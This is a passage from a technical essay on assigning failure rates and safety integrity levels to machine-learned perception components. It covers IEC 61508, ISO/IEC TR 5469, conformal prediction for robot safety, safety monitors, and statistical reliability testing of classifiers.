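An invented example shows how uncertainty in the estimates increases false alarms. Suppose the left class has mean 0, the right class has mean 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the developers know these values, a threshold of 1.96 gives the required α, and the system wrongly reports a person in 2.1 percent of the cases where nobody is there. If they must estimate the values and get the same numbers from 100 examples per class, the cautious bounds raise the threshold to 2.56 and false alarms to 7.4 percent. With 10,000 examples per class, the threshold is 2.01 and the false alarm rate is 2.4 percent. With less data, the system therefore stops unnecessarily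 more often, but the dangerous error stays within its budget.

But the method behaves well because Braband and Schäbe assumed the bell curve, and they say that a real application would have to justify this. The assumption matters more as the target becomes stricter. At SIL 4 the limit on PFD is 10⁻⁴, and the same division allows an α of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which puts the threshold about four standard deviations above the left mean. A sample of 10,000 left objects would contain, on average, only 0.25 objects beyond that point, so the claimed probability comes almost entirely from the formula for the curve. If one left object in a thousand belonged to a group the developers had never sampled, such as people crouching behind a pallet, and that group fell beyond the threshold, the true α would be at least 0.001, or forty times the allowance.

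### A criterion from safety sensors

Morikawa and Matsubara looked for a method that engineers already accept for components whose output varies with the surroundings. They found one in IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification that IEC (2019) published for sensors that protect people from machinery, where no standard for the particular type of sensor is sufficient. A radar unit may measure the same distance slightly differently in rain and in dry air. Morikawa and Matsubara argue that a learned model resembles such a sensor and can meet the same criterion:

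P > 1 − L/D

P is the probability that an output is safe, L is the upper limit on PFH, and D is how many times per hour the machine requests an output on which safety depends. Each such request is a demand, so D and 1 − P are r and p in the earlier formula for the hourly failure rate. D(1 − P) must be less than L, so 1 − P must be less than L/D.

The specification sorts sensors into performance classes, and Morikawa and Matsubara give the class for SIL 3 as one in which P exceeds 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. They do not mention a demand rate for this figure, but the SIL 3 upper limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour implies one. Dividing that limit by 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ gives four demands an hour. The neighbouring classes, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, also fit this rate if they correspond to SIL 2 and SIL 4.

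For a distance measurement, P is the share of outputs that fall within a tolerated error. Suppose a camera estimates how far away a person is, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and only overestimates are dangerous. To keep the probability of a dangerous overestimate below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, the controller needs a margin of about 5.5 standard deviations, or 11 centimetres. That margin would be easy to add, but a learned model may also miss the person entirely, and the resulting error is unrelated to the standard deviation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) therefore models perception failures separately from ordinary measurement error, and treats very large errors as failures too. It adds that accurately estimating a reliable component's failure rate takes a lot of data because failures are so rare.

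IEC has since moved some way toward Morikawa and Matsubara's idea. In 2023 it published a further part of the specification that explicitly covers algorithms based on training data. If such an algorithm gives a confidence level for its output, the probabilities must satisfy the formula and table that Morikawa and Matsubara borrowed. It also requires training data of sufficient quality and compliance with a functional safety or software engineering standard. A draft that would turn the 2019 specification into a full international standard, IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026) (Slovenian for "Safety of machinery"), went to a vote that closed on May 1, 2026. Its contents list includes a table of minimum probabilities "at high demand rate".

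Morikawa and Matsubara scored five ways of fitting learned models into functional safety on cost and difficulty. Giving the model a share of the failure budget tied for the best score with relying on a record of past use. It requires measurements but no additional hardware. They noted that engineers have little experience with this approach, that each industry should discuss whether the specification is suitable, and that developers have to measure again after every retraining.

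### What counts as one demand

A developer who took 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ from the table as a general accuracy requirement for SIL 3 could be badly wrong. If each of the 36,000 images that the robot's camera delivers in an hour is a demand, the limit is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per image, 9,000 times stricter than the table's figure. A model that only just met the table's figure on every image would fail dangerously at 9 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or about once every 46 days of continuous operation, which is far above even the SIL 1 band.

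If each approach by a person counts as a demand and there are 20 approaches an hour, the same model would fail at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. The right way to count has to be determined from the machine and how long it can safely wait, because the criterion doesn't specify one.

If the arm has to begin stopping within half a second of a person crossing the two-metre line, the system has five images in which to react. Each crossing then counts as one demand, and a dangerous failure is a crossing that produces no stop signal within those five images. Under this definition, P describes the model together with the rule that turns its outputs into a stop, so changing the rule from "any one image" to "three images in a row" changes P even if the model stays the same. The definition also has to cover what happens after the first detection. If the arm restarts as soon as the system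 no longer detects a person, someone who stays in the zone for a minute gives the model many more chances to fail, and counting one demand per approach would miss those extra chances.

Pai gives an example of this kind from aviation, in which a camera looks for a particular airport sign while an aircraft taxis. The safety analysis of the whole aircraft allows the learned component a probability of missing the sign of less than 2 × 10⁻⁴, averaged over taxi operations. Pai derives a requirement per image from the number of images and the number of detections needed to confirm the sign. If there are four images and one detection is enough, the probability of missing the sign in all four is the fourth power of the probability of missing it in one, so the model may miss it in nearly 12 percent of images. This assumes that misses in successive images are independent, which they seldom are. A failure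 probability that looks unattainable per image can be quite modest per demand, and much of the disagreement over whether learned models can ever meet a SIL comes from comparing per-image figures with per-demand ones.

Because the demand rate D depends on the site, a manufacturer who states a PFH for a camera also has to state the largest D for which that figure holds.

### A calculated PFH for a camera system

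Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) made the most complete attempt at such a calculation in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*. They built a camera system that predicts how a person near a robot arm will move, and calculated a PFH for it. They aimed for performance level d in ISO 13849-1, which many collaborative robot applications require. Level d covers rates from 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same band as SIL 2.

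The system uses neural networks to find 13 joints of the person's body in images from two cameras, and geometry to turn these into positions in space. Another network uses the last 50 poses (two seconds) to predict the next ten (0.4 seconds). The system then surrounds each predicted joint with a sphere large enough to allow for error, and joins the spheres into a volume that the body might occupy. Every four milliseconds, a conventional program checks whether the arm could carry out its next movement and then brake to a stop without entering that volume. If so, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise it follows the last stopping movement that passed the check.

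The size of the spheres comes from conformal prediction, a method for turning the output of any predictor into a set that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. The developers hold back n examples from training. For each one they calculate a score, here the distance between the predicted and true positions of a joint, divided by the network's predicted uncertainty. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up, where ε is the error probability they accept. In use, the radius of a sphere is that score multiplied by the network's predicted uncertainty.

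This reasoning does not assume that the scores are normally distributed or require any understanding of the network. If a new example comes from the same source as the n old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1, so the chance that it ranks above the chosen position is at most ε. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the old and new examples arrived carries no information. Thumm and colleagues chose an ε of 10⁻⁴, which requires an n of at least 9,999 because with fewer examples the required position lies beyond the end of the list.

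A joint outside its sphere does not by itself hurt anyone, since the person may be on the other side of the room. But a contact during a movement that passed the check can only happen if some joint was outside its sphere. Thumm and colleagues therefore write:

PFH = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

N is the number of checks per hour, which is 900,000 with a check every four milliseconds. P(F) is the probability that a prediction fails, meaning that at least one joint leaves its sphere, and P(D | F) is the probability of a contact given such a failure. They estimated P(F) from Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movement, in which they found 436 prediction failures. To estimate P(D | F), they placed the failed predictions at random positions and angles around a simulated robot 2.65 × 10¹¹ times, or about 600 million times for each failure. Four placements led to a contact.

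They compared several ways of setting the size of the volume:

| Method | Median volume (m³) | Contacts in simulation | Upper bound on PFH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum human speed of 2 m/s | 0.686 | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal prediction, one threshold for all joints and times | 0.413 | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Conformal prediction, separate thresholds | 0.090 | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Network's own uncertainty, no conformal calibration | 0.011 | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

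Their preferred version, with separate thresholds, has a PFH of at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ with 99.999 percent confidence, just inside the band for performance level d. Its volumes are less than a seventh the size of those based on the conventional assumption that a person may move at 2 metres per second in any direction, so the robot has to stop less often.

Without calibration, as the last row shows, the calculated rate is 17,000 times as high, or one dangerous failure every 62 hours. The network was far too confident in its predictions, and conformal prediction corrected this using held-back examples, without changing the network. All four methods were tested on the same recordings and the same simulated robot, so weaknesses in the data are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

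### How much the calculated PFH shows

The absolute figure is much less certain than the comparison. It is the product of 900,000 checks an hour, a bound of 1.3 percent on prediction failures, and a bound of about one contact in 12 billion failed predictions. The learned model's reliability lowers the figure by a factor of less than 100. Nearly all of the remaining reduction comes from the simulation, in which the person is usually far from the arm.

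Thumm and colleagues assumed that someone is always within ten metres of the robot but is in its path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. If the risk of contact grows in proportion to that time, about seven more seconds per hour would push the failure rate above the limit for level d. A person who worked in the robot's path for the whole hour would face a rate of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, worse than SIL 1 permits. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge this dependence by stating their result "under our test distribution", but a buyer who reads only the headline figure could easily miss it.

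All 436 prediction failures came from recordings of one person. The researchers trained the network on five people, used a sixth for validation and calibration, and tested on a seventh. Because successive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses, they calculated the bound from a reduced effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. This corrects for repetition within the recordings, but it cannot show how much people differ. The 99.999 percent confidence therefore applies to new recordings of the same person doing the same kinds of things, not to someone who is taller or walks with a limp.

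Simulating more placements would not help with this. If contacts continued at four per 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements, further simulation could lower the bound from 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, but the new bound would still depend on the same 436 failures. A reader may mistake hundreds of billions of trials for as many observations of human behaviour, but the simulation added none.

The exchangeability assumption may already be failing slightly. Conformal prediction should have kept the miss rate for individual joints at 10⁻⁴ or below, but it was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ on the test person, after a change only from one person to another within the same collection of recordings. A factory would add different clothes, tools and lighting, and the method cannot be used to calculate how much the miss rate would then rise.

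The researchers also excluded some difficult cases. They discarded test data in which any part of the body moved faster than 2 metres per second, so that the conventional method's assumption would hold. They assumed that one person is present throughout and left entry and exit to future work, although entry is perhaps the most important moment for a camera that guards a robot.

The system includes a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, which replaces a suspect pose with an earlier prediction. The monitor distinguished normal images from pictures of tigers almost perfectly. On the human recordings, it removed only two of the 436 failures, so most of the dangerous predictions came from inputs it classified as normal.

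Thumm and colleagues call the bound necessary but not sufficient for performance level d. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the other factors that determine a performance level: the architecture of the safety function, each channel's mean time to dangerous failure, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, and resistance to common-cause failures. Measures against software faults are also required. The camera system has a single channel without redundant hardware, so it cannot reach the standard's fault-tolerant categories on its own.

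The result also leaves little of the budget for other failures, because prediction errors alone may use 95 percent of the level d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the cameras, computer and power switch contributed 8 × 10⁻⁸, as in the earlier robot example, the total would be 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ and the system would not meet level d.

### How large a share a model can use

A share of the budget is useful to a learned model only if the budget is large enough, and in some applications it is larger than the robot example suggests. Thomas and Conrad (2025) report in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless trains, considers a PFD of 1 percent an appropriate target for its perception functions. If the learned model received half of that, it could miss one dangerous obstacle in 200. Developers can test whether it meets that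 limit with a realistic number of obstacles.

The target is open to dispute. Thomas and Conrad describe a simple estimate that a human driver errs about once in a thousand hours, which would set a high standard for the machine. They also cite a study in which drivers could avoid only 30 percent of collisions, even in good visibility, because trains take so long to stop. By that measure, a far less reliable system might still improve on a human. Analysts have proposed levels from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3.

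The proposal stops working at the upper end of that range. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska studied obstacle detection for driverless freight trains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023). They concluded from published performance data that a single learned component cannot reach the rates for SIL 3, and they propose redundant channels instead. Thomas and Conrad also expect individual learned components to reach only the lower integrity levels, with the design of the whole system providing the rest.

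Braband and Schäbe do not claim to have solved the problem either, but they offer two ways to avoid a full assessment of the model. Either its errors have no critical consequences, or a simpler conventional system, built to the necessary SIL, checks every dangerous decision and takes over the responsibility. For all other cases they set a challenge in which a developer receives points in a plane, divided into two classes by an unknown rule. The developer may choose any learning method and has some control over the number of points. The developer must then state the assumptions under which a safety argument would satisfy a standard such as IEC 61508, and explain how someone could check those assumptions in practice. If nobody can do this for points with two coordinates, they write, at least some classes of learning algorithm cannot be used for safety.

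## The view that a learned model's errors are design faults and need no rate

Braband and Schäbe's challenge arises only if a learned model needs a failure rate, and a long tradition in software safety holds that it doesn't. A frozen model repeats its errors, so they count as systematic failures, for which IEC 61508 requires no rate. On this view, developers should treat the model like other software, removing as many faults as they can and designing the rest of the system so that the remaining errors do no harm.

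There are good reasons not to state a failure rate. An engineer who learns that the model misses people behind pallets can retrain it on images of such cases or move the pallets. If the engineer instead writes "10⁻⁴ per approach" on the data sheet, a fixable fault starts to look like a property of the product. Supporting a low rate also takes an enormous amount of evidence, and a developer under pressure may supply a figure without it. Once that figure is in the PFH sum, it looks no different from hardware figures based on years of component data.

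Civil aviation deliberately avoids assigning failure probabilities to software. Its software standard, DO-178C, gives each program a level from A to E based on how severe the consequences of a failure could be, and the level determines how thoroughly developers must review, test and trace the code. Aviation authorities set numerical limits for whole systems, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for failures that could destroy the aircraft. But a software level does not imply any failure rate, so analysts cannot enter one in their calculations as they would for a pump. Work on AI in aviation has started with the same approach. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists a planned aeronautical standard for products that contain AI, which has "process standard" in its title.

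IEC 61508 is less consistent, because Part 7 includes an annex on statistical evidence for software. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a 2022 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one committee member reported that nearly everyone agreed the annex was not enough, but that there was much disagreement about what to add. The member had set up a German committee on the question in 2016, but it fell apart.

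### Whether the usual measures work on a learned model

The argument for omitting a failure rate for ordinary software is that reviews, coding rules and tests have removed most of the faults. Those measures work less well on a learned model. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes how each software technique in IEC 61508 applies to AI. According to the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged, most of the techniques suit the libraries that carry out the calculations, but coding standards are "very difficult" to apply to the trained model, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application.

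Testers of conventional software often measure branch coverage, running tests until every branch of the code has executed. For the valve controller, this guarantees at least one test above 10 bar and one below. A neural network typically has no branching statements, so a single image of an empty floor may execute every line of its code. Coverage would then be 100 percent even though no test image had shown a person.

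TR 5469 therefore adds measures for data and training. In one of its examples, two people independently annotate every image, and a third re-annotates a random 10 percent. Engineers can also list what might go wrong at each stage of training. Such measures can uncover missing or mislabelled examples, but TR 5469 gives no figure for how far they reduce dangerous errors. Finding that figure would require measuring the errors.

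### What "not recommended" means

Braband and Schäbe point out that the IEC 61508 entry marking AI "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward covers only fault correction, such as estimating the reading of a failed sensor. The entry therefore neither forbids nor approves a model that recognises people.

"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, since a developer may still use the technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees. The entry may change, as TR 5469 lists it as under review. The European railway software standard, *Railway Applications*, has a broader entry for AI and machine learning, which makes no recommendation for or against their use at the lowest grade. Its working group plans to add guidance, but only on uses that are not critical to safety.

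### How TR 5469 sorts uses and technologies

TR 5469 has a finer classification, with one scale for what the AI does and another for how well existing methods can deal with it. The robot examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, able to decide automatically | The camera model stops the arm |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, unable to decide automatically | A model warns that the lens is dirty |
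| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool helps to write the stopping program |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool helps to write the lens warning |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A scheduling model changes how often people approach |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model counts boxes on a separate computer |

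The other scale has three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For class III, no such methods are known. One product may contain several classes, because the libraries that run a network can be class I while the trained network is class II or III. At level D the class makes no difference, because the model is isolated from the safety function.

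In a worked example, TR 5469 puts a car's camera-based perception network at level A1 and in class II. The robot's camera model would probably be classified the same way. The classification leads to a set of requirements, but not a failure rate or a SIL.

TR 5469 still calls for developers to derive an acceptable failure rate from the goals for the whole system when nobody can prove that a core function is correct. That rate and a chosen level of confidence determine how much testing they need. According to the report, many trained models are deterministic in use, but engineers usually describe their performance statistically when the inputs are complex.

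TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events in the input data more often than they occur in reality. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the share of errors in the test is then no longer the failure rate in use. Testers have to reweight the results to match the operational profile to get that rate.

### Standards for road vehicles and standards in preparation

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) covers both malfunctions and insufficient performance. A perception model has insufficient performance if it runs as designed but recognises too few pedestrians. The specification covers safety requirements for the function, the quality and completeness of data, measures in the vehicle's architecture to limit failures, and testing. The developer brings the results together in an assurance argument, which links each safety claim to its evidence.

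The next edition of IEC 61508 will refer to AI directly, and its draft definitions include "software technology classes". Under the 2025 draft of the general requirements, the standard applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, but not to class III. The draft does allow SILs for the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, so a SIL 3 claim for a robot's computer need not cover the model that recognises people.

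Final voting on the general requirements has closed, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The changes IEC lists include a clearer distinction between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a component achieves. Systematic capability is a grade from 1 to 4 for how well development measures guard against design faults, and has no failure rate. People who think a learned model needs no rate would presumably want a grade of this kind for it.

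TS 22440 is meant to supply the missing requirements for class II. DIN's 2025 German project notice for the first part, *Artificial intelligence*, lists requirements on processes, methods and architectures, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as applying to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. The third part, which contains application examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute.

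TR 5469 sets no numerical target for a learned model, and the published scopes of ISO/PAS 8800, the first part of TS 22440 and the new IEC 61508 do not include one. IEC 61508 keeps its SILs, but they apply to complete safety functions, and according to a note in the 2025 draft, the standard does not assign a final SIL to part of a function. A developer who wants a number for the model still has to derive it from the target for the whole function.

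### A monitor that carries the SIL

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by not relying on the model for safety. A safety monitor is a separate, conventionally assured component that checks the model's output or the system's state and puts the system in a safe state when necessary. Only the monitor has to meet a SIL. This is the main architectural way to handle systematic errors in a learned model, and TR 5469 likewise favors an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on a better model.

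A monitor can either switch to a back-up or restrict the model to a range of actions that engineers have shown to be safe, an arrangement known as a safety cage. The back-up may be a simpler conventional controller or just a switch that cuts the power.

The range has to allow for motion. A trolley that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so a monitor that acts one metre from a wall is too late. For such cases, TR 5469 recommends barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that define a set of states from which the controller can always keep the machine safe. If engineers know of neither a back-up nor safe limits, Egawa and Mariani's overview calls for redundant learned models with a safety reserve.

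The monitor has to be independent of the model in several respects. If both run on one computer, a fault in the model's software must not overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processor time. The 2025 draft of IEC's software requirements has an annex with separate clauses on "spatial" and "temporal" independence. A separate computer removes much of this problem, but the monitor also needs its own source of information, because glare on a shared camera may cause both to fail. TR 5469 permits learned monitors, provided that developers consider how independent they are of the model. However, a learned monitor also makes errors, which again raises the question of whether such errors need a rate.

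### The monitor calculation

A monitored system fails dangerously when the model makes a dangerous error and the monitor misses it:

system rate = (model's dangerous errors per hour) × (share of those errors that the monitor misses)

Suppose the model errs dangerously once in ten hours and the monitor misses one in a thousand of these errors. The system then fails at 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴ per hour, or about once every 14 months of continuous operation. That is ten times the upper limit of SIL 1, so the system meets no SIL even though the monitor catches 99.9 percent of dangerous errors. To reach the buyer's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour with the same monitor, the model may err dangerously at most once in 10,000 hours.

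The table shows how good the monitor has to be for a system rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 20 approaches an hour.

| Model's dangerous errors | Largest share the monitor may miss |
|---|---|
| On every approach | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Once an hour | 10⁻⁷ |
| Once in 10 hours | 10⁻⁶ |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 10⁻³ |

The top row describes a model that is always wrong. If the monitor is good enough for that model, nobody needs to know the real model's error rate, and the view that it needs no rate is correct. But that monitor must meet a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per approach, the same limit the camera system would have to meet without a monitor. The monitor must therefore provide all of the safety, and the model can only improve the machine's ordinary performance. With any weaker monitor, the designer is relying on the model to be right most of the time and needs to know how often it is wrong.

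The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 already covers this situation. A designer may treat a control system as not safety-related even if its failures place demands on a safety system. The designer must support the control system's claimed rate of dangerous failures with data, and may not claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. The model in the example, at 10⁻⁴, could qualify. It would carry no SIL but would still need a measured rate.

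Monitors reduce the testing that the model needs. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour at 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, which four robots could accumulate in a year, while 10⁻⁷ takes thirty million. But the monitor must also be tested, and to show at the same confidence that it misses at most one error in a thousand, testers must see it catch about 3,000 model errors in a row. A model that errs once in 10,000 hours would take thirty million hours to produce that many, so testers would have to create errors artificially, and the result would depend on how closely these resemble real ones.

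The share of model errors that the monitor misses must also be measured in situations where the model errs. Suppose the monitor is a laser scanner that misses one approach in a thousand overall but one in fifty when a person wears dark clothing. If half of the model's errors involve dark clothing, the scanner misses about 1 percent of the model's errors, and the system's failure rate is about ten times the rate calculated from the overall figure.

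The calculation requires the rate at which a working monitor misses model errors, and a SIL certificate for the monitor does not provide it. The certificate's PFH is the rate at which the monitor's hardware fails dangerously. A speed limiter with excellent hardware may still do nothing about a person the camera has missed.

### When a conventional monitor can check a perception task

A conventional monitor works well when an instrument can measure the dangerous condition directly. An engineer can write a complete rule for speed, pressure or distance to the nearest object. It is harder to monitor whether a person is within two metres. To check a camera model's report that nobody is there, the monitor would have to recognise people, which is the task for which the developers chose a learned model.

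The usual solution is to have the monitor check something simpler and more cautious. A laser scanner can stop the arm whenever any object comes within two metres. If only people enter that zone, the scanner may be enough protection. But if 180 carts and 20 people enter it every hour, the arm stops 200 times, and 90 percent of the stops are unnecessary. The factory may have bought the camera to tell carts from people. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can make the learned component behave like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using a learned component.

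Designers can sometimes divide the task instead. In Thumm and colleagues' robot system, a conventional program monitors the arm's movements and can stop an unsafe one, but it cannot detect when the neural networks have wrongly predicted where the person will be.

Other monitors check for signs that the model may be wrong. One could flag a person who disappears between two images taken a tenth of a second apart. That would catch flickering outputs like those before the fatal Uber accident, but not a person whom the model never detected. Monitors for unfamiliar inputs also miss errors. According to TR 5469, simple boundaries on acceptable inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The input monitor in Thumm and colleagues' system missed nearly all of the failed predictions.

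A conventional monitor can therefore meet the SIL requirement for a perception task if a simple measurement covers every dangerous case, the machine can reach a safe state in time, and the owner can accept unnecessary stops. A slow robot in a fenced area may meet all three conditions, but a car on a motorway usually cannot, because braking hard for every unidentified object is dangerous.

### Ladkin's criticism of the assumed architecture

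In some systems the learned component helps keep the machine under control, so a monitor cannot simply switch it off. Ladkin criticises TR 5469 for not accommodating one such type, adaptive control, in which a learned network modifies the commands sent to a machine's actuators. Besides the airliner project, NASA used it in the early 2000s on a modified F-15 fighter, so that a pilot could still fly with the usual controls after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces.

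TR 5469, as Ladkin quotes it, describes AI as a model that contains knowledge and an algorithm that queries the model. Ladkin calls such a model an oracle. A program might query it to find out whether a medical scan looks normal. The algorithm is ordinary software that contains little knowledge of the application, so engineers can often assure it under existing standards. In adaptive control, the learned network is inside the controller and issues commands instead of answering queries, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

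The published wording answers part of this criticism. It describes AI as a model and its parameters, which usually come from training and contain the knowledge of the application. That description fits a network inside a controller as well as it fits an oracle. TR 5469 also discusses limits on a learned controller's commands. However, for levels A to C, its classification covers only models that have finished learning, which excludes a network that keeps adapting in flight.

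Ladkin also argues that a safety function monitoring an adaptive controller would have to sit between the controller and the actuators, and would presumably use the controller's internal model of the vehicle and its surroundings. If that model is wrong, the error affects both the controller and the monitor, and the monitor may approve a dangerous command. This problem is relevant to monitors in general.

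One reply to Ladkin is that TR 5469 contains no requirements, so engineers whose system does not fit its architecture are free to use another. Ladkin agrees that the document is purely informative, but points out that courts and other organisations use IEC documents, binding or not, to learn how the profession thinks things should be done. After an accident, engineers who had set TR 5469 aside for good reasons might still have to defend that decision in court.

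## The view that reliability must be stated for a described use

Errors caused by a design fault can still have a rate, because the demands that trigger them arrive unpredictably. Software reliability engineers have worked on this basis for decades and treat failure probability as a property of a program in a particular use.

On this view, no one can check the claim that "the camera model fails once in 10,000 times" unless it comes with an operational profile, a definition of failure, a unit of exposure and a confidence level. For the robot, the operational profile is how often people approach upright, crouching or behind a pallet. The definition of failure could be something such as no stop signal within half a second of a person crossing the line, and the unit of exposure could be an image, an approach or an hour. At a confidence level of 95 percent, an assessor who has seen no failures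 in 300 approaches can rule out a failure probability above 1 percent, but not one of 0.5 percent.

The evidence for such a claim comes from statistical testing, which *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) defines as testing with randomly generated cases that have the same probabilities as in actual use. The share of failed tests then directly estimates the failure probability. The statistical annex in IEC 61508 covers a related approach for existing software with a record of operation, but Ladkin (2015) concluded that the annex is not a helpful guide.

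### Finding faults and measuring a failure rate

Most software tests are designed to find faults rather than measure reliability, so testers choose the hard or suspicious cases most likely to reveal them. Zhao compares this to driving lessons, in which the instructor keeps returning to manoeuvres the learner does badly. A learner who struggles with hill starts will therefore stall more often in lessons than on ordinary journeys.

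Adams's IBM study found many faults that each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years, which shows that the number of faults is a poor guide to the rate of failures. According to Hatton, only around 2 percent of the faults caused most of the failures that users observed. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of the "5,000-year faults" prevents 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

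The 5,000-year faults hardly matter in office software, but they can matter in a safety function, because 5,000 years is only 44 million hours. Five such faults, if all were dangerous, would together cause 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is above the robot buyer's limit.

Designers of public benchmarks for AI models often choose difficult tasks to expose weaknesses and to separate good models from better ones. A score of 60 percent on such a benchmark is useful for comparing models, but a user with mostly easy tasks will see a failure rate far below 40 percent, and a user whose tasks are unlike any in the benchmark may see a higher one.

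Fault-finding tests can still help estimate a failure rate if the assessor corrects for how the test cases were chosen. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents a method that selects inputs a neural network is likely to get wrong and still produces an unbiased estimate of the network's accuracy in operation.

Suppose that one in 10,000 approaches to the robot is from behind a pallet. Testers stage 1,000 of these approaches and 1,000 ordinary ones. The model misses 200 of the approaches from behind a pallet, a serious weakness, and none of the ordinary ones. The raw failure rate is 10 percent, but weighted by the profile it is 0.0001 × 0.2 + 0.9999 × 0 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. This estimate is uncertain, because 1,000 ordinary approaches without a failure are consistent with a failure probability of up to 0.3 percent, 150 times the estimate. To make it more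 precise, the testers would have to spend most of their effort from then on testing ordinary approaches.

### The cell method for classifiers

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) adapted this tradition to learned classifiers in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They estimate the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi), the chance that the model mislabels an input drawn from the operational profile. This is the earlier formula for p with every wrong label counted as a failure, though an assessor can count only the dangerous ones. When the model detects objects in a video, they count as an input only the image in which an object first appears, so that successive inputs are separate encounters rather than near-copies of each other.

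They demonstrate the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, which has the same form as the one Braband and Schäbe set. In the Siemens challenge, the points lie in a square, and the developer must state an upper bound on the probability that the model misclassifies the next point. If the points represented traffic lights, labelling a red light green would be dangerous.

The method first divides the square, which has sides of length 1, into cells small enough to contain only one class each. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues made the cells 0.004 wide. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

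They then estimate how often an input will fall in each cell. They use kernel density estimation, a standard technique that places a small smooth hump over every data point and adds the humps together. The height of the surface at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the probability that the next point lands there. This step requires only the points' locations, not their labels.

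Next they estimate what share of each cell the model gets wrong by generating random points in the cell and checking the model's answers. If the cell contains labelled data, they take the label as the correct answer. If the cell is empty, they use the answer the model gives most often there. If a cell contains both classes, they cautiously assume that the model is always wrong there.

Finally, they multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products:

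pmi = Σ (probability of meeting cell i) × (share of cell i that the model gets wrong)

A cell that receives one input in 1,000, and in which the model misclassifies 10 percent of points, adds 10⁻⁴ to the total, while a cell that receives one input in a billion adds only 10⁻⁹ even if the model is always wrong there.

For the Siemens data, the result was 0.489 percent. An average that treated every cell as equally common would have given 0.298 percent. The profile raises the estimate by nearly two thirds because the model makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where the points in these data are also dense.

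Dong and colleagues repeated the exercise on two more artificial data sets, one with sparse data and one with dense data.

| Data set | Cells | Error on test data | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |

In the last two columns, the pmi is lower than the error on the test data in every row, by a factor of nearly ten for the sparse data and 1.5 for the dense data. This is a problem because the method assumes that the data follow the operational profile, and if they do, both figures estimate the same quantity. Dong and colleagues attribute the low pmi to the robustness of the models, meaning that small changes to an input seldom change the answer.

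The treatment of empty cells may explain part of the gap. If the model is wrong throughout an empty cell, its own majority vote labels the wrong answer as correct, and the cell counts as free of errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would fit the pattern in the table. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is a strong assumption where a model performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label such regions. Their 97.5 percent confidence bound for the Siemens data is 0.490 percent, barely above the estimate, but it does not cover this kind of error. If the estimate is too low for this reason, a wider bound that accounted for the error would be better for a safety argument.

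### From points to images

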